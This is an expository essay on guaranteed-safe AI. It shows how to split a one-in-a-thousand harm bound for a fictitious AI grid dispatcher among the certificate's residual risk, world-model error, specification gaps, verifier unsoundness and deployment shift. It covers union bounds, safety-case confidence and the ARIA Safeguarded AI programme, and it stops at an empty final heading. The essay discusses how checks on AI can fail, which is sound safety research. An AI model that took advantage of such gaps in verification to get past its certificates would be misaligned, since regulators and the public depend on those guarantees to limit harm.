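# Dividing a guaranteed-safe AI error budget among world model, specification, verifier and deployment shift

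## What a guaranteed-safe AI system promises and where the promise can fail

A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a mathematical argument, which others can check, that it will cause a defined kind of harm with no more than a stated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of research agendas with a common design. Besides the AI, the builders supply a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the outside world. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are forbidden and how improbable they must be. The verifier is the procedure that establishes or checks a bound on the probability of a forbidden outcome, relative to the world model. The checkable evidence for the bound, such as a proof, is called the certificate.

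"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, takes its standard from older branches of engineering. It notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing can also yield a failure rate, but only for the conditions of the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same kind of road, among drivers who behave as they did during the test. That figure may no longer hold if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

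In a fictitious example, an AI dispatches power on a regional grid, deciding every five minutes how much each power station and battery feeds in so that supply matches demand and no line is overloaded. A regulator sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year on the probability of a harmful blackout, meaning a loss of supply caused by the AI's decisions in which someone dies or is seriously injured. This limit is the harm bound, the top-level upper limit on the probability of real harm over a stated period. Nobody could confirm by observation that the AI meets it, because ruling out a higher annual rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a harmful blackout. The operator therefore relies on a certificate and needs to know how much of the 1 in 1,000 it covers.

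### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues give the mathematical version in an appendix. It starts from a set of actions *A*, a set of world states *S* and a set of observations *O*. On the grid, an action sets the output of every generator for the next five minutes, an observation is a batch of meter readings and forecasts, and a state includes things that no meter reads, such as the temperature of every stretch of line. Write Π for the set of all policies and *M* for the set of all world models. A guaranteed-safe AI system is then a tuple ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩ with these entries:

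- The policy, π : (*O* × *A*)* × *O* → Δ(*A*), is the AI. It takes the history of observations and actions, together with the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over actions.
- The world model, *m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)), takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over observations and states. If the set has a single member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model.
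- The specification, ψ : Π × *M* → [0, 1], gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. For the dispatcher a natural choice is the highest probability of a forbidden outcome within a year that the world model permits under this policy.
- The verifier, *V* : Π × *M* → P([0, 1]), is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*) and returns a set of values, for instance the interval from 0 to 0.0002.

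The system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) lies in a permissible set. If the regulator permits values up to 0.0002, the dispatcher passes when the verifier's entire interval is below that limit.

The tuple does not include the real world. The world model can be any function of the right type, so a policy may meet the specification perfectly relative to *m* while the real grid behaves differently. The condition also applies to the verifier's output, *V*(π, *m*), rather than to the quantity of interest, ψ(π, *m*), and the formal definition does not require the output to contain the true value. In the main text, Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring towards caution where feasible, and that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. No proof relative to *m* can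 establish either requirement, because both compare a formal object with something outside the formalism.

One objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complex to model adequately. Proponents reply, in part, that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other route to safe AI also depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The point about assumptions seems right, but it doesn't quantify how wrong any particular model is. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a certificate needs a model that people can audit, and an AI might predict a power grid very well with internal machinery that no engineer can read.

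### Where a harmful blackout can come from

The *certified residual* is the probability of a forbidden outcome that the certificate still allows within the world model. Suppose the dispatcher's specification forbids any loss of supply to more than 50,000 customers for more than an hour, and the certificate bounds the probability of that outcome at 2 in 10,000 per year. Even if all the engineers' assumptions are true, an unlucky run of generator failures may leave the AI with too little reserve power. The remaining 8 in 10,000 of the harm bound must then cover four sources of error that the certificate gives no information about.

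*World-model error* means that the world model is wrong under conditions for which the engineers built and validated it. Suppose they validated their model for air temperatures up to 35 °C, but it understates how much one power line heats up and sags in still air. On a windless afternoon at 30 °C, the AI loads that line to a level that is safe according to the model. The line sags into a tree and trips, its load moves to the neighbouring lines, and they trip as well.

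*Deployment shift* means that conditions after deployment move outside the range for which the engineers validated the world model. Eighteen months after the AI starts work, a cluster of data centres connects to the grid. When the voltage dips briefly, they all switch to their own generators in the same second, and the sudden surplus of power knocks several power stations offline. The world model described the old grid correctly, but that grid had no load of this kind.

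World-model error and deployment shift are easy to confuse, because in both cases the grid does something the model ruled out. A failure counts as deployment shift only if it happens outside the recorded conditions for which the model was validated. Had the sagging line failed at 39 °C, the blackout would count as deployment shift, although the physics is the same. An operator who never records the validated temperatures, connected loads and market rules can reclassify a failure afterwards, which leaves both shares of the budget undefined. The remedies differ too. More measurement before deployment reduces world-model error, but it cannot reveal the effect of data centres that nobody has yet planned. Sometimes the AI itself causes the shift. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, because using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.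 For example, battery owners might learn to predict the dispatcher and trade against it.

A *specification gap* exists when real harm occurs without any outcome that the specification forbids. Suppose that during a heat wave the AI rotates 50-minute power cuts among districts of 40,000 customers each. No single cut is large or long enough to be forbidden, but a patient dies during the second one because their home ventilator stops. This can happen even if the world model predicted every cut exactly and the proof has no errors.

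*Verifier unsoundness* means that the verifier accepts a bound that does not hold for the world model or the deployed system. A rounding error in the verifier might lead it to accept a proof of a 2 in 10,000 bound when the correct figure for the model is 2 in 1,000. The proof may also be correct for the neural network the engineers submitted, but a contractor then compresses the network to fit cheaper hardware, so a slightly different policy runs the grid.

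An error budget gives the certified residual and each of these four sources a share of the harm bound, and requires the shares to add up to no more than that bound.

### Chance, ignorance and missing probabilities

Aleatory uncertainty is chance in how events turn out, such as whether a generator fails tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fixed fact. For example, an engineer could check whether the protective relays at an old substation, which disconnect a line when its current gets too high, have the settings given in the manual. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which nobody can justify a single probability. Modellers often represent it by a set of probability distributions.

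The formal world model can represent all of these because it returns a set of probability distributions. Each distribution accounts for chance. Ignorance can be represented as a weighted average over hypotheses, which is the Bayesian approach, or as several unweighted members of the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets for human behaviour, since it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. The model then lists a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one of them.

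The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the annual probability of a forbidden blackout is 1 in 10,000 if the relay settings match the manual and 1 in 100 if they do not. Engineers who put the probability of a mismatch at 1% can take the weighted average, 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, which is about 0.0002, the certificate's 2 in 10,000. Engineers who see no basis for the 1% must keep both possibilities in the set. The verifier then has to report the worse figure, 1 in 100, which is ten times the entire harm bound.

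Averaging has a further drawback when the uncertainty is epistemic. Bad luck with generators in one year has little bearing on the next, but wrong relay settings stay wrong, and the risk remains at 1 in 100 every year until somebody inspects the substation. Doubts about the relays can raise the certified residual if the engineers write them into the world model, but a mistake they never considered counts as world-model error. A low certified residual may therefore mean that the dispatcher is safe or that the engineers left too many doubts out of the model.

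### Event, horizon and conditions

A bound such as "safe to 1 in 1,000" must specify the event it limits, which for blackouts means settling both severity and cause. Safety engineers often use a societal risk curve, which gives the yearly frequency of accidents at each magnitude, and a single harm bound is one point on such a curve. Cause matters because storms black out parts of a grid under any dispatcher. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. That baseline would be far too generous for a dispatcher, since a grid that nobody dispatches blacks out. Comparison with the existing control room makes more sense.

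The horizon is the period or number of steps over which the bound must hold. At a constant rate, a 1 in 1,000 probability of harm per year becomes about 1 in 100 over ten years and nearly 4 in 100 over forty. The number of steps matters as much as the number of years. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably satisfies its specification relative to a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy satisfies the specification in the real world over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A dispatcher that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. With ε at one in a hundred million, the result permits a failure probability of about 1.05 in 1,000 over that year, slightly more than the whole harm bound.

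Another proposal is to deploy a system for a limited period only, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This shortens the period that the verifier has to cover. Because the risks of successive periods accumulate, the annual risk falls only if engineers find and correct problems between verifications.

The conditions on a guarantee are the easiest part to leave out. The dispatcher's certificate applies only up to 35 °C and to the loads connected at the time. A harm bound with the same conditions would hold only for the part of the year when they are met, but the public is exposed to the risk all year. The operator can switch the grid to a backup controller whenever the conditions are not met, and count the backup's risk as well. Otherwise the AI keeps running, and part of the error budget has to go to deployment shift.

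### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, set out the original plan. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The gatekeeper's primary requirement was to prove that the other system met its specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences. Suggested demonstrations included balancing electricity grids. Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, because the certification would treat those models as ground truth.

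In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's £18 million machine-learning strand and decided to broaden its toolkit for modelling and proof, which until then had focused narrowly on controlling physical systems. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications as well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in mid-2026, the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat, and rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as technical adviser.

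In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million into tooling, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and puts cybersecurity first. The thesis keeps the aim of handling Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one framework and still lists energy dispatch as a possible application. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. More work is also needed, according to the thesis, to assure an outsider that a proof concerns the system in question, since a proof about a different system is one form of verifier unsoundness.

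ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals dated 20 May, lists the same limits. Proofs remove bugs only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete; the threat model may omit real attack paths; and assumptions about the trusted parts of the computer may fail in deployment. ARIA therefore planned to pay three to six teams to build and verify security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team to spend one week of each cycle trying to break it. The move to software changes the error budget, because a proof that a program never violates a property has a certified residual of zero. All the remaining risk then lies in the error sources, and a week of failed attacks does not by itself quantify any of them.

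The call stayed open through the autumn, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA*. By early December, the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, had it under a new heading, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Proposals were still welcome, and the first-round teams had not yet been announced. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks some of the theoretical projects on uncertainty and proof certificates as active and others as closed. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year, so the programme looks unlikely to produce a certified grid dispatcher directly.

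## Adding the error sources into one bound on harm

The grid operator holds a certificate about a model, but the regulator's limit of 1 in 1,000 per year applies to the real grid. To bound the risk there, the operator lists every way a harmful blackout could happen despite the certificate and adds up the probabilities.

### From the certificate to the real grid

Take a horizon of one year. Let *H* be the event that a harmful blackout occurs, and let *F* be the event that an outcome the specification forbids occurs on the real grid. Harm can come with or without a forbidden outcome. Write *G* for harm without one, which is the specification gap. Whenever *H* happens, *G* or *F* happens too, so

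P(*H*) ≤ P(*G*) + P(*F*).

The certificate supplies a limit *r* on the probability of a forbidden outcome, the certified residual. This limit carries over to the real grid only under three premises. The world model must not understate the probability of a forbidden outcome under the conditions for which the engineers validated it. The verifier's bound must be true of the model and of the system that actually runs. And conditions must stay inside the validated range. Call the failures of these premises *W* (world-model error), *U* (verifier unsoundness) and *D* (deployment shift). If a forbidden outcome occurs, then either a premise has failed or the grid has had the kind of bad luck that the certificate allows for:

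P(*F*) ≤ P(*W*) + P(*U*) + P(*D*) + P(*F* and none of *W*, *U*, *D*).

While all three premises hold, a forbidden outcome has a probability of at most *r*, so the last term is at most *r*. Substituting this into the first line gives

P(*H*) ≤ *r* + P(*W*) + P(*G*) + P(*U*) + P(*D*).

In words, the probability of real harm is at most the certified residual plus world-model error, specification gap, verifier unsoundness and deployment shift.

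Both steps rely on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For two events, the exact probability is the sum minus the probability that both happen, so leaving out the subtraction never gives too low a figure. The operator therefore doesn't have to assume that the errors are independent, and in fact they aren't. A single heat wave can push the temperature past 35 °C, expose a line rating that the engineers got wrong and trigger the rota of short power cuts that the specification permits. The sum is still an upper bound when errors are connected in this way, though the true probability may be well below it.

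The sum has five terms, which are the four errors and *r*, the risk of blackout that the certificate itself permits. If an operator divides the whole 1 in 1,000 among model, specification, verifier and deployment shift, the total exceeds the budget by *r*.

The bound should use the probability that conditions leave the validated range and a harmful blackout follows, rather than P(*D*), the probability that they leave the range at all. If the temperature passes 35 °C in most summers, P(*D*) is close to 1 and would exceed the budget by itself. The derivation still works with the narrower event, and with the matching ones for *W* and *U*, because a failed premise that does no harm contributes nothing to *H*. But the narrower terms need an argument about what happens after a premise fails. An operator without one has to count the full probability of the failure, as if every failure led to a blackout.

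### The shares on the grid

Suppose an engineer has now visited the old substation and found that the relay settings match the manual. The certificate's bound falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the figure for correct settings, and leaves 9 in 10,000 for the four error sources. An illustrative division, with each share limiting the yearly probability of a harmful blackout by that route, looks like this:

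| Term | Share per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certified residual | 0.0001 | Several generators fail in the same hour |
| World-model error | 0.0004 | A line sags further in still air than the model predicts |
| Deployment shift | 0.0003 | New data centres all disconnect in the same second |
| Specification gap | 0.00015 | A patient dies during a permitted 50-minute cut |
| Verifier unsoundness | 0.00005 | The verifier accepts a false bound because of a rounding error |
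| Total | 0.001 | |

The certificate accounts for a tenth of the total bound on harm. Even a proof that forbidden outcomes never happen in the model would free only a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the other error sources.

The share for world-model error has to cover 105,120 decisions a year. The bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues is valid only if ε limits the chance of a model error at each step given no earlier error. The union bound doesn't need this condition. It limits the failure probability to *n*ε, which is almost equal to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ when ε is tiny. To keep the year's total within 0.0004, ε would have to be below about 1 in 263 million.

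### The same sum in logic, safety cases and contracts

Philosophers of logic arrived at this rule by asking how uncertain a valid argument's conclusion can be when its premises are uncertain. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine defined a proposition's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. They noted that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion never exceeds the sum of its premises' uncertainties, which Adams and Patrick Suppes had each proved in print in the 1960s. The error budget is an instance of this theorem. Its conclusion is that no harmful blackout happens this year, and its premises are that the model is right, that the verifier's bound is true, that conditions stay in range, that the permitted bad luck doesn't occur, and that harm never occurs without a forbidden outcome.

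A second theorem in the paper implies that no calculation can justify a lower total from the same figures. If every premise is essential, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows without it, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties. All five premises of the budget are essential. The grid's risk reaches the full 0.001 if no two failures coincide and each ends in a harmful blackout. A lower figure requires further facts about how the failures overlap or what follows from them.

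The theorem also explains why a conclusion can be unreliable even when each of its many premises is nearly certain. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a particular ticket loses has an uncertainty of only 0.001. Together, all 1,000 such statements entail that no ticket wins, which is false. A world model also depends on many premises. If its share of the error budget, 0.0004, is divided equally among 200 line ratings, each rating can have at most a 2 in a million probability of being wrong.

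Redundancy eases this. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people call themselves Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, but the conclusion that at least 600 are still holds if a few answers are wrong. The operator could get a similar benefit from two verifiers that check the same bound, provided the argument fails only if both are unsound. The verifier term is then at most the smaller of the two error probabilities, and lower still if the verifiers' errors are independent.

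Safety engineers call this rule the "sum of doubts" and use it in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the sum remains valid when claims are correlated, while multiplying the confidence in each claim assumes independence. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both yield very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and take little account of how the argument is built. For example, two subclaims may address the same danger in different ways, in which case the second should raise confidence. This objection seems weaker against the five-term sum, in which each premise rules out a different route to harm. It would apply fully if an operator split one term into dozens of overlapping checks and added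 a doubt for each.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. With either method, 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. They doubt that assessors could be that confident about future events. A harm bound of 1 in 1,000, split equally over five premises, would require 99.98% confidence in each. The sum is exact when no two of the failures can happen together, though the paper mistakenly gives the condition as independent doubts.

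Engineers who verify a system part by part do similar sums with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component will do if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches to each contract a lower limit on the probability that the system satisfies it. If two contracts have limits *p*₁ and *p*₂, their combination has a limit of *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, which adds their permitted failure probabilities. In one test case, an emergency braking system has to keep a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The researchers assume that full braking slows the car as required with a probability of at least 99%, prove that the software brakes when the measured distance is too short, and test the distance sensing in simulation. Their overall lower limit is 94.59%. Of the 5.41% permitted failure probability, one percentage point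 comes from the brakes and most of the rest from distance sensing.

The guarantee holds for the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and the road to future work. Such contracts can therefore break the certified residual down by component, but they don't give any of the error budget's other four terms.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) presents an older theory that multiplies success probabilities, whereas the newer theory adds failure probabilities. If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least β₁ and β₂, they satisfy the combined contract with a probability of at least β₁β₂. Two components at 90% therefore give 81%, compared with 80% under the newer theory. The product is valid because contracts can be combined only if their random inputs are separate, and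 the theory treats those inputs as independent. This condition would rarely hold on a power grid, where the weather affects wind farms, demand and line temperatures at the same time.

### When the model is only slightly wrong

So far each premise has either held or failed. That suits a relay setting, but it suits forecast errors much less, because no statistical model reproduces a real grid's probabilities exactly, so a premise that the model is perfect would always be false. For errors of degree, the operator can measure how far apart two probability distributions are with the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If one model puts the probability of a blackout at 0.0001 and another at 0.0003, the TV between them is at least 0.0002, and it is larger if they differ more on some other event.

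Three distributions matter here, each describing everything that could happen on the grid in a year with the AI in control. *Q*₁ is the world model's, *Q*₂ belongs to the real grid under the conditions of validation, and *Q*₃ belongs to the grid after deployment. The difference between what the deployed grid does and what the model predicts splits into two steps:

*Q*₃(*F*) − *Q*₁(*F*) = [*Q*₃(*F*) − *Q*₂(*F*)] + [*Q*₂(*F*) − *Q*₁(*F*)].

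Neither bracket can exceed the corresponding distance. This is the triangle inequality, by which a detour through an intermediate point is never shorter than the direct way. Therefore

*Q*₃(*F*) ≤ *Q*₁(*F*) + TV(*Q*₁, *Q*₂) + TV(*Q*₂, *Q*₃).

The real probability of a forbidden outcome is at most the sum of the certified probability, the distance from the model to the validated world, and the distance from the validated world to the deployed world. If the world model is a set of distributions, the first distance is the one from the nearest member of the set to the validated world, because the certificate's bound applies to every member.

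With the shares from the grid, the certified probability is 0.0001 and the distances are at most 0.0004 and 0.0003, so the probability of a forbidden blackout is at most 0.0008. Adding the probabilities of the specification gap and verifier unsoundness, which are still treated as events, brings the total back to 0.001. The distances cover a whole year. If the model's predictions for a single five-minute step can be off by a distance of δ, the distance over the year's *n* steps can grow to *n*δ, so the model again needs an accuracy of about 1 in 263 million at each step.

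The event form works better when a mistake is either present or absent and nobody can say how much it would matter, such as a wrong relay setting, a line missing from the network map, or a false step in a proof. The distance form is for imperfections that are certainly present and measurable. A fault entered in both forms uses up budget twice. For example, engineers might limit the distance due to forecast errors to 0.0002 and also put the probability that "the model is wrong" at 0.0004, partly because of bad forecasts. The total is still a valid upper limit, but it is higher than necessary, so the operator may reject a system that meets the harm bound.

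The engineers could soundly combine the two forms by claiming that the distance is at most 0.0002 and allowing a probability of 0.0002 that this claim is false. The first figure covers the imperfection they know about, and the second covers the possibility that they measured it wrongly. The two figures add up to the share of 0.0004, with nothing counted twice.

### Adding chance to ignorance

The certified residual describes chance, whereas the 0.00005 probability of verifier unsoundness represents ignorance about whether the operator's proof is right. The operator can legitimately add the two, provided it accepts the result as a limit on how strongly someone with its information should expect a harmful blackout this year, which need not match a frequency. Suppose 1,000 identical regions each ran the dispatcher under the same certificate. The bound would allow an average of one harmful blackout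 a year among them, but an error in the shared proof would affect every region at once, so they would probably have either many years with few or no harmful blackouts or a year with a large number of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible to account for chance inside the safety argument and for ignorance in a separate statement of confidence in that argument. The operator would then report, for instance, that the annual probability of a harmful blackout is below 1 in 10,000 and that it is 99% sure of this. But a regulator whose limit is a single number still has to know whether those two numbers together meet it.

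British nuclear regulators faced a version of this problem with the Sizewell B power station in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. After reviewing the whole plant's safety case, the regulators accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that, because experts were fairly confident of the stronger figure, it was safe to treat the weaker one as true. Their 2011 paper, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, works out when that inference is valid.

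Let *p* be the system's true but unknown probability of failure on a demand, and suppose an expert is willing to say only that *p* is at most *y* with confidence 1 − *x*. The doubt is *x*. The expert's probability that the next demand fails is the average of *p* over everything the expert considers possible. To find the highest average consistent with the statement, push every possibility as far up as it will go. The share 1 − *x* that lies between 0 and *y* moves to *y*, and the share *x* that lies above *y* moves to 1, where the system always fails. The average is then

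*y*(1 − *x*) + 1 · *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For the grid, one year counts as one demand. If the operator claims that the annual probability of a harmful blackout is at most 0.0001 and wants the regulator to accept 0.001 as a single figure, the doubt *x* must satisfy *x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* ≤ 0.001. This gives *x* ≤ 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.0009, so the operator needs about 99.91% confidence. The grid's budget also allots 0.0009 in total to the four error sources. The two calculations differ only by the product *xy*, which here is less than one in ten million. This product appears because the certificate claims only that the probability is low *if* the premises hold. Adams and Levine did not study conditional premises, but remarked that products of probabilities can replace the sum of uncertainties when premises are conditional. Here the product is (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), the probability that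 the premises hold and nothing goes wrong by chance.

If someone is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a worst case of slightly more than 1 in 100, because the remaining 1% of doubt might conceal a system that always fails. Even a claim of 1 in 1,000, which may seem safe, is therefore unjustified. Strengthening the original claim cannot bring the result below *x*, even if *y* is zero, as with a proof that no forbidden outcome is possible.

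Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative to be useful on its own, but show that the bound falls quickly as the system operates without failure. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the worst case is 0.0105 before any operation, 0.0030 after one demand without a failure, and 0.00057 after fifty. The first success rules out a system that always fails, and further successes make other high failure probabilities less likely. The worst case never drops below 0.0005, because the expert said nothing about how probability is distributed below that point.

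The same method would take the grid's figure from 0.001 to about 0.0003 after a single harmless year. This drop is not very informative, because most of it comes from ruling out the possibility that the AI causes a harmful blackout every year, which few people would have taken seriously. The calculation also assumes that next year's conditions resemble this year's, so it does not account for deployment shift.

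Ignorance and chance also add up differently over time. Bishop and colleagues warn against extending a limit for one demand to many demands by raising the matching success probability to a power. The grid's ten-year figure of about 0.01 treats each year as independent. But if the 0.0009 is doubt about fixed facts, such as whether the proof is correct, it should be counted only once. The worst case over ten years is then 1 − 0.9991 × 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.0019. The true figure for a real budget would lie between the two, because a proof's correctness doesn't change from year to year, but new kinds of load can appear on the grid every year.

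### Confidence in several limits at once

The shares in the budget are themselves estimates. Engineers will often support an upper limit with data and give it a confidence level, commonly 95%. If they use 95% for each of the four error sources, each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 20%, so all four hold together with at least 80% confidence. If the four pieces of evidence were independent, that figure would be 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. To get 95% confidence in all four limits together without assuming independence, the engineers need 98.75% confidence in each.

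Vin and colleagues do assume independence when combining confidence levels. Their tool adds the failure probabilities of two contracts but multiplies the confidence levels, so in the braking example two pieces of evidence at 99.9% combine to 99.8%. The assumption makes little difference at such levels, since subtracting the two 0.1% doubts from 100% would also give 99.8%. It could still be wrong if both pieces of evidence came from the same flawed test rig.

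An 80% confidence level means that the method produces correct limits 80% of the time, and the operator has to decide whether to treat it as an 80% degree of belief that these particular limits hold. If so, the formula of Bishop and colleagues applies with *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.001, and the worst-case probability of harm is about 0.2, some 200 times the harm bound of 0.001. A budget can therefore add up to exactly 0.001 and still give the regulator no useful limit on the probability of harm.

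The operator could meet the harm bound by having extreme confidence in each limit, or by reducing the damage when an estimate turns out wrong. The formula gives 0.2 because it assumes that if any limit fails, the dispatcher causes a harmful blackout every year. Suppose instead that independent protective equipment keeps the annual probability at or below 0.003 even if some of the four limits fail, and that the five shares add up to 0.0005. The worst case is then 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.001. The operator would meet the harm bound with 95% confidence in each limit, but would also have to be practically certain of the protective equipment.

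## How far the sum overstates the risk

The grid's five shares add up to an upper limit of 0.001, and the true risk may be much lower. Adding probabilities counts a blackout twice if two errors caused it together. It also counts every error as a blackout, except those the operator can show are harmless. And if the operator adds up the risk of every five-minute decision, an error that lasts an hour counts twelve times. Harmless errors and repeated counting can inflate a bound many times over, while coinciding errors can at most double the grid's total.

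### Errors that coincide

The four error shares come to 0.0009. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9996 × 0.9997 × 0.99985 × 0.99995 ≈ 0.0008997,

and the grid's total would fall by less than 0.03%. Two rare, unrelated errors almost never occur in the same year, so there is very little double counting to remove.

At the other extreme, the three rarer errors might occur only in years when the world model also fails, for instance because a heat wave causes all of them. The probability of at least one error is then 0.0004, the world model's share. The certified residual of 0.0001 must still be added, because it covers only forbidden outcomes that occur while every premise holds. The total is 0.0005, half the original figure.

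These extremes illustrate the Fréchet inequalities, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any events with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ,

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

The upper limit is the union bound, capped at 1. The lower limit is the largest of the four error probabilities. This is at least their average, so the probability of at least one error is at least a quarter of the sum. The sum is therefore at most four times the true probability, and the ratio reaches four only if the errors are equally likely and always occur together. With the grid's unequal shares, the maximum ratio is 0.0009/0.0004, or 2.25, before the operator adds the certified residual.

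To get below the sum, the operator needs to know how often errors occur in pairs. The Hunter–Worsley bound uses this information. Draw each error as a point, and join the points with lines so that all of them are connected and no lines form a loop. Four points need three lines. Each line stands for the probability that both of its errors occur, and

P(at least one) ≤ (sum of the single probabilities) − (sum of the pair probabilities on the lines).

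This is safe because every year with an error still counts at least once. If *k* errors occur in a year, the first sum counts that year *k* times. At most *k* − 1 lines can join those *k* points without forming a loop, so the subtraction removes at most *k* − 1 of the counts. The loop-free set of lines with the largest total gives the tightest bound.

Suppose that world-model error and deployment shift coincide with a probability of at least 0.0002 per year, and that deployment shift and the specification gap coincide with a probability of at least 0.0001. The line joining verifier unsoundness to the others has a value of zero, so the grid's total falls from 0.001 to 0.0007. But the operator must prove that the errors coincide *at least* this often, because subtracting too much would make the bound false. Such evidence is hard to get for coincidences expected once in 5,000 or 10,000 years.

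*Bounds for the Probability of a Union* (Platz, 1982) applies pairwise bounds to fault trees, which safety engineers use to diagram how component failures combine into an accident. These bounds improve on the sum mainly when the events are likely or strongly connected. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) proves that if every pair of events is independent, the capped sum is at most 4/3 of the tightest possible bound. Two tosses of a fair coin reach that ratio, because the probabilities of heads on each toss add up to 1, while the probability of at least one head is 3/4. For the grid, the pairwise correction lowers the sum by only about 0.0000002.

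### Errors that do no harm

If the 0.0004 share for world-model error counts every model failure as a harmful blackout, but only 1 failure in 50 would lead to one, that term would shrink to 0.000008 and the total would drop to about 0.0006. If the same ratio also held for deployment shift and verifier unsoundness, the total would be 0.000265. The specification gap can't shrink this way because it is real harm by definition.

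An aircraft guidance system shows how large this effect can be. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed an experimental system that keeps a plane on the centreline of a taxiway using TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images. In bright light, TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong category for 8.75% of the test images. At that rate, it would make an average of 3.5 heading errors in 40 time steps, so a sum that treated each error as an accident would exceed 1. Yet the probability that the plane strays too far from the centreline in those 40 steps was at most 0.030, provided there is at least a 90% chance that it starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Most heading errors evidently do no harm, presumably because the controller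 corrects the plane's course after the next good reading.

Watson and colleagues could calculate this because they had a model of how the plane responds to each reading. The grid operator would need comparable evidence for the figure of 1 in 50. If engineers saw 149 model failures in a row without a harmful blackout, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 50 failures causes one. At 0.0004 failures a year, this would take about 370,000 years. They could simulate the failures instead, but the simulator may contain the same mistakes as the world model.

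Even 149 genuine failures would not justify the full credit, because 5% doubt remains. Under the worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues, 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 50 supports a single figure of 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.069, or about 1 in 14. The operator also cannot multiply the probability of a model failure by the usual failure rate of the grid's protective equipment, because a heat wave could cause both to fail.

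### Adding over many steps

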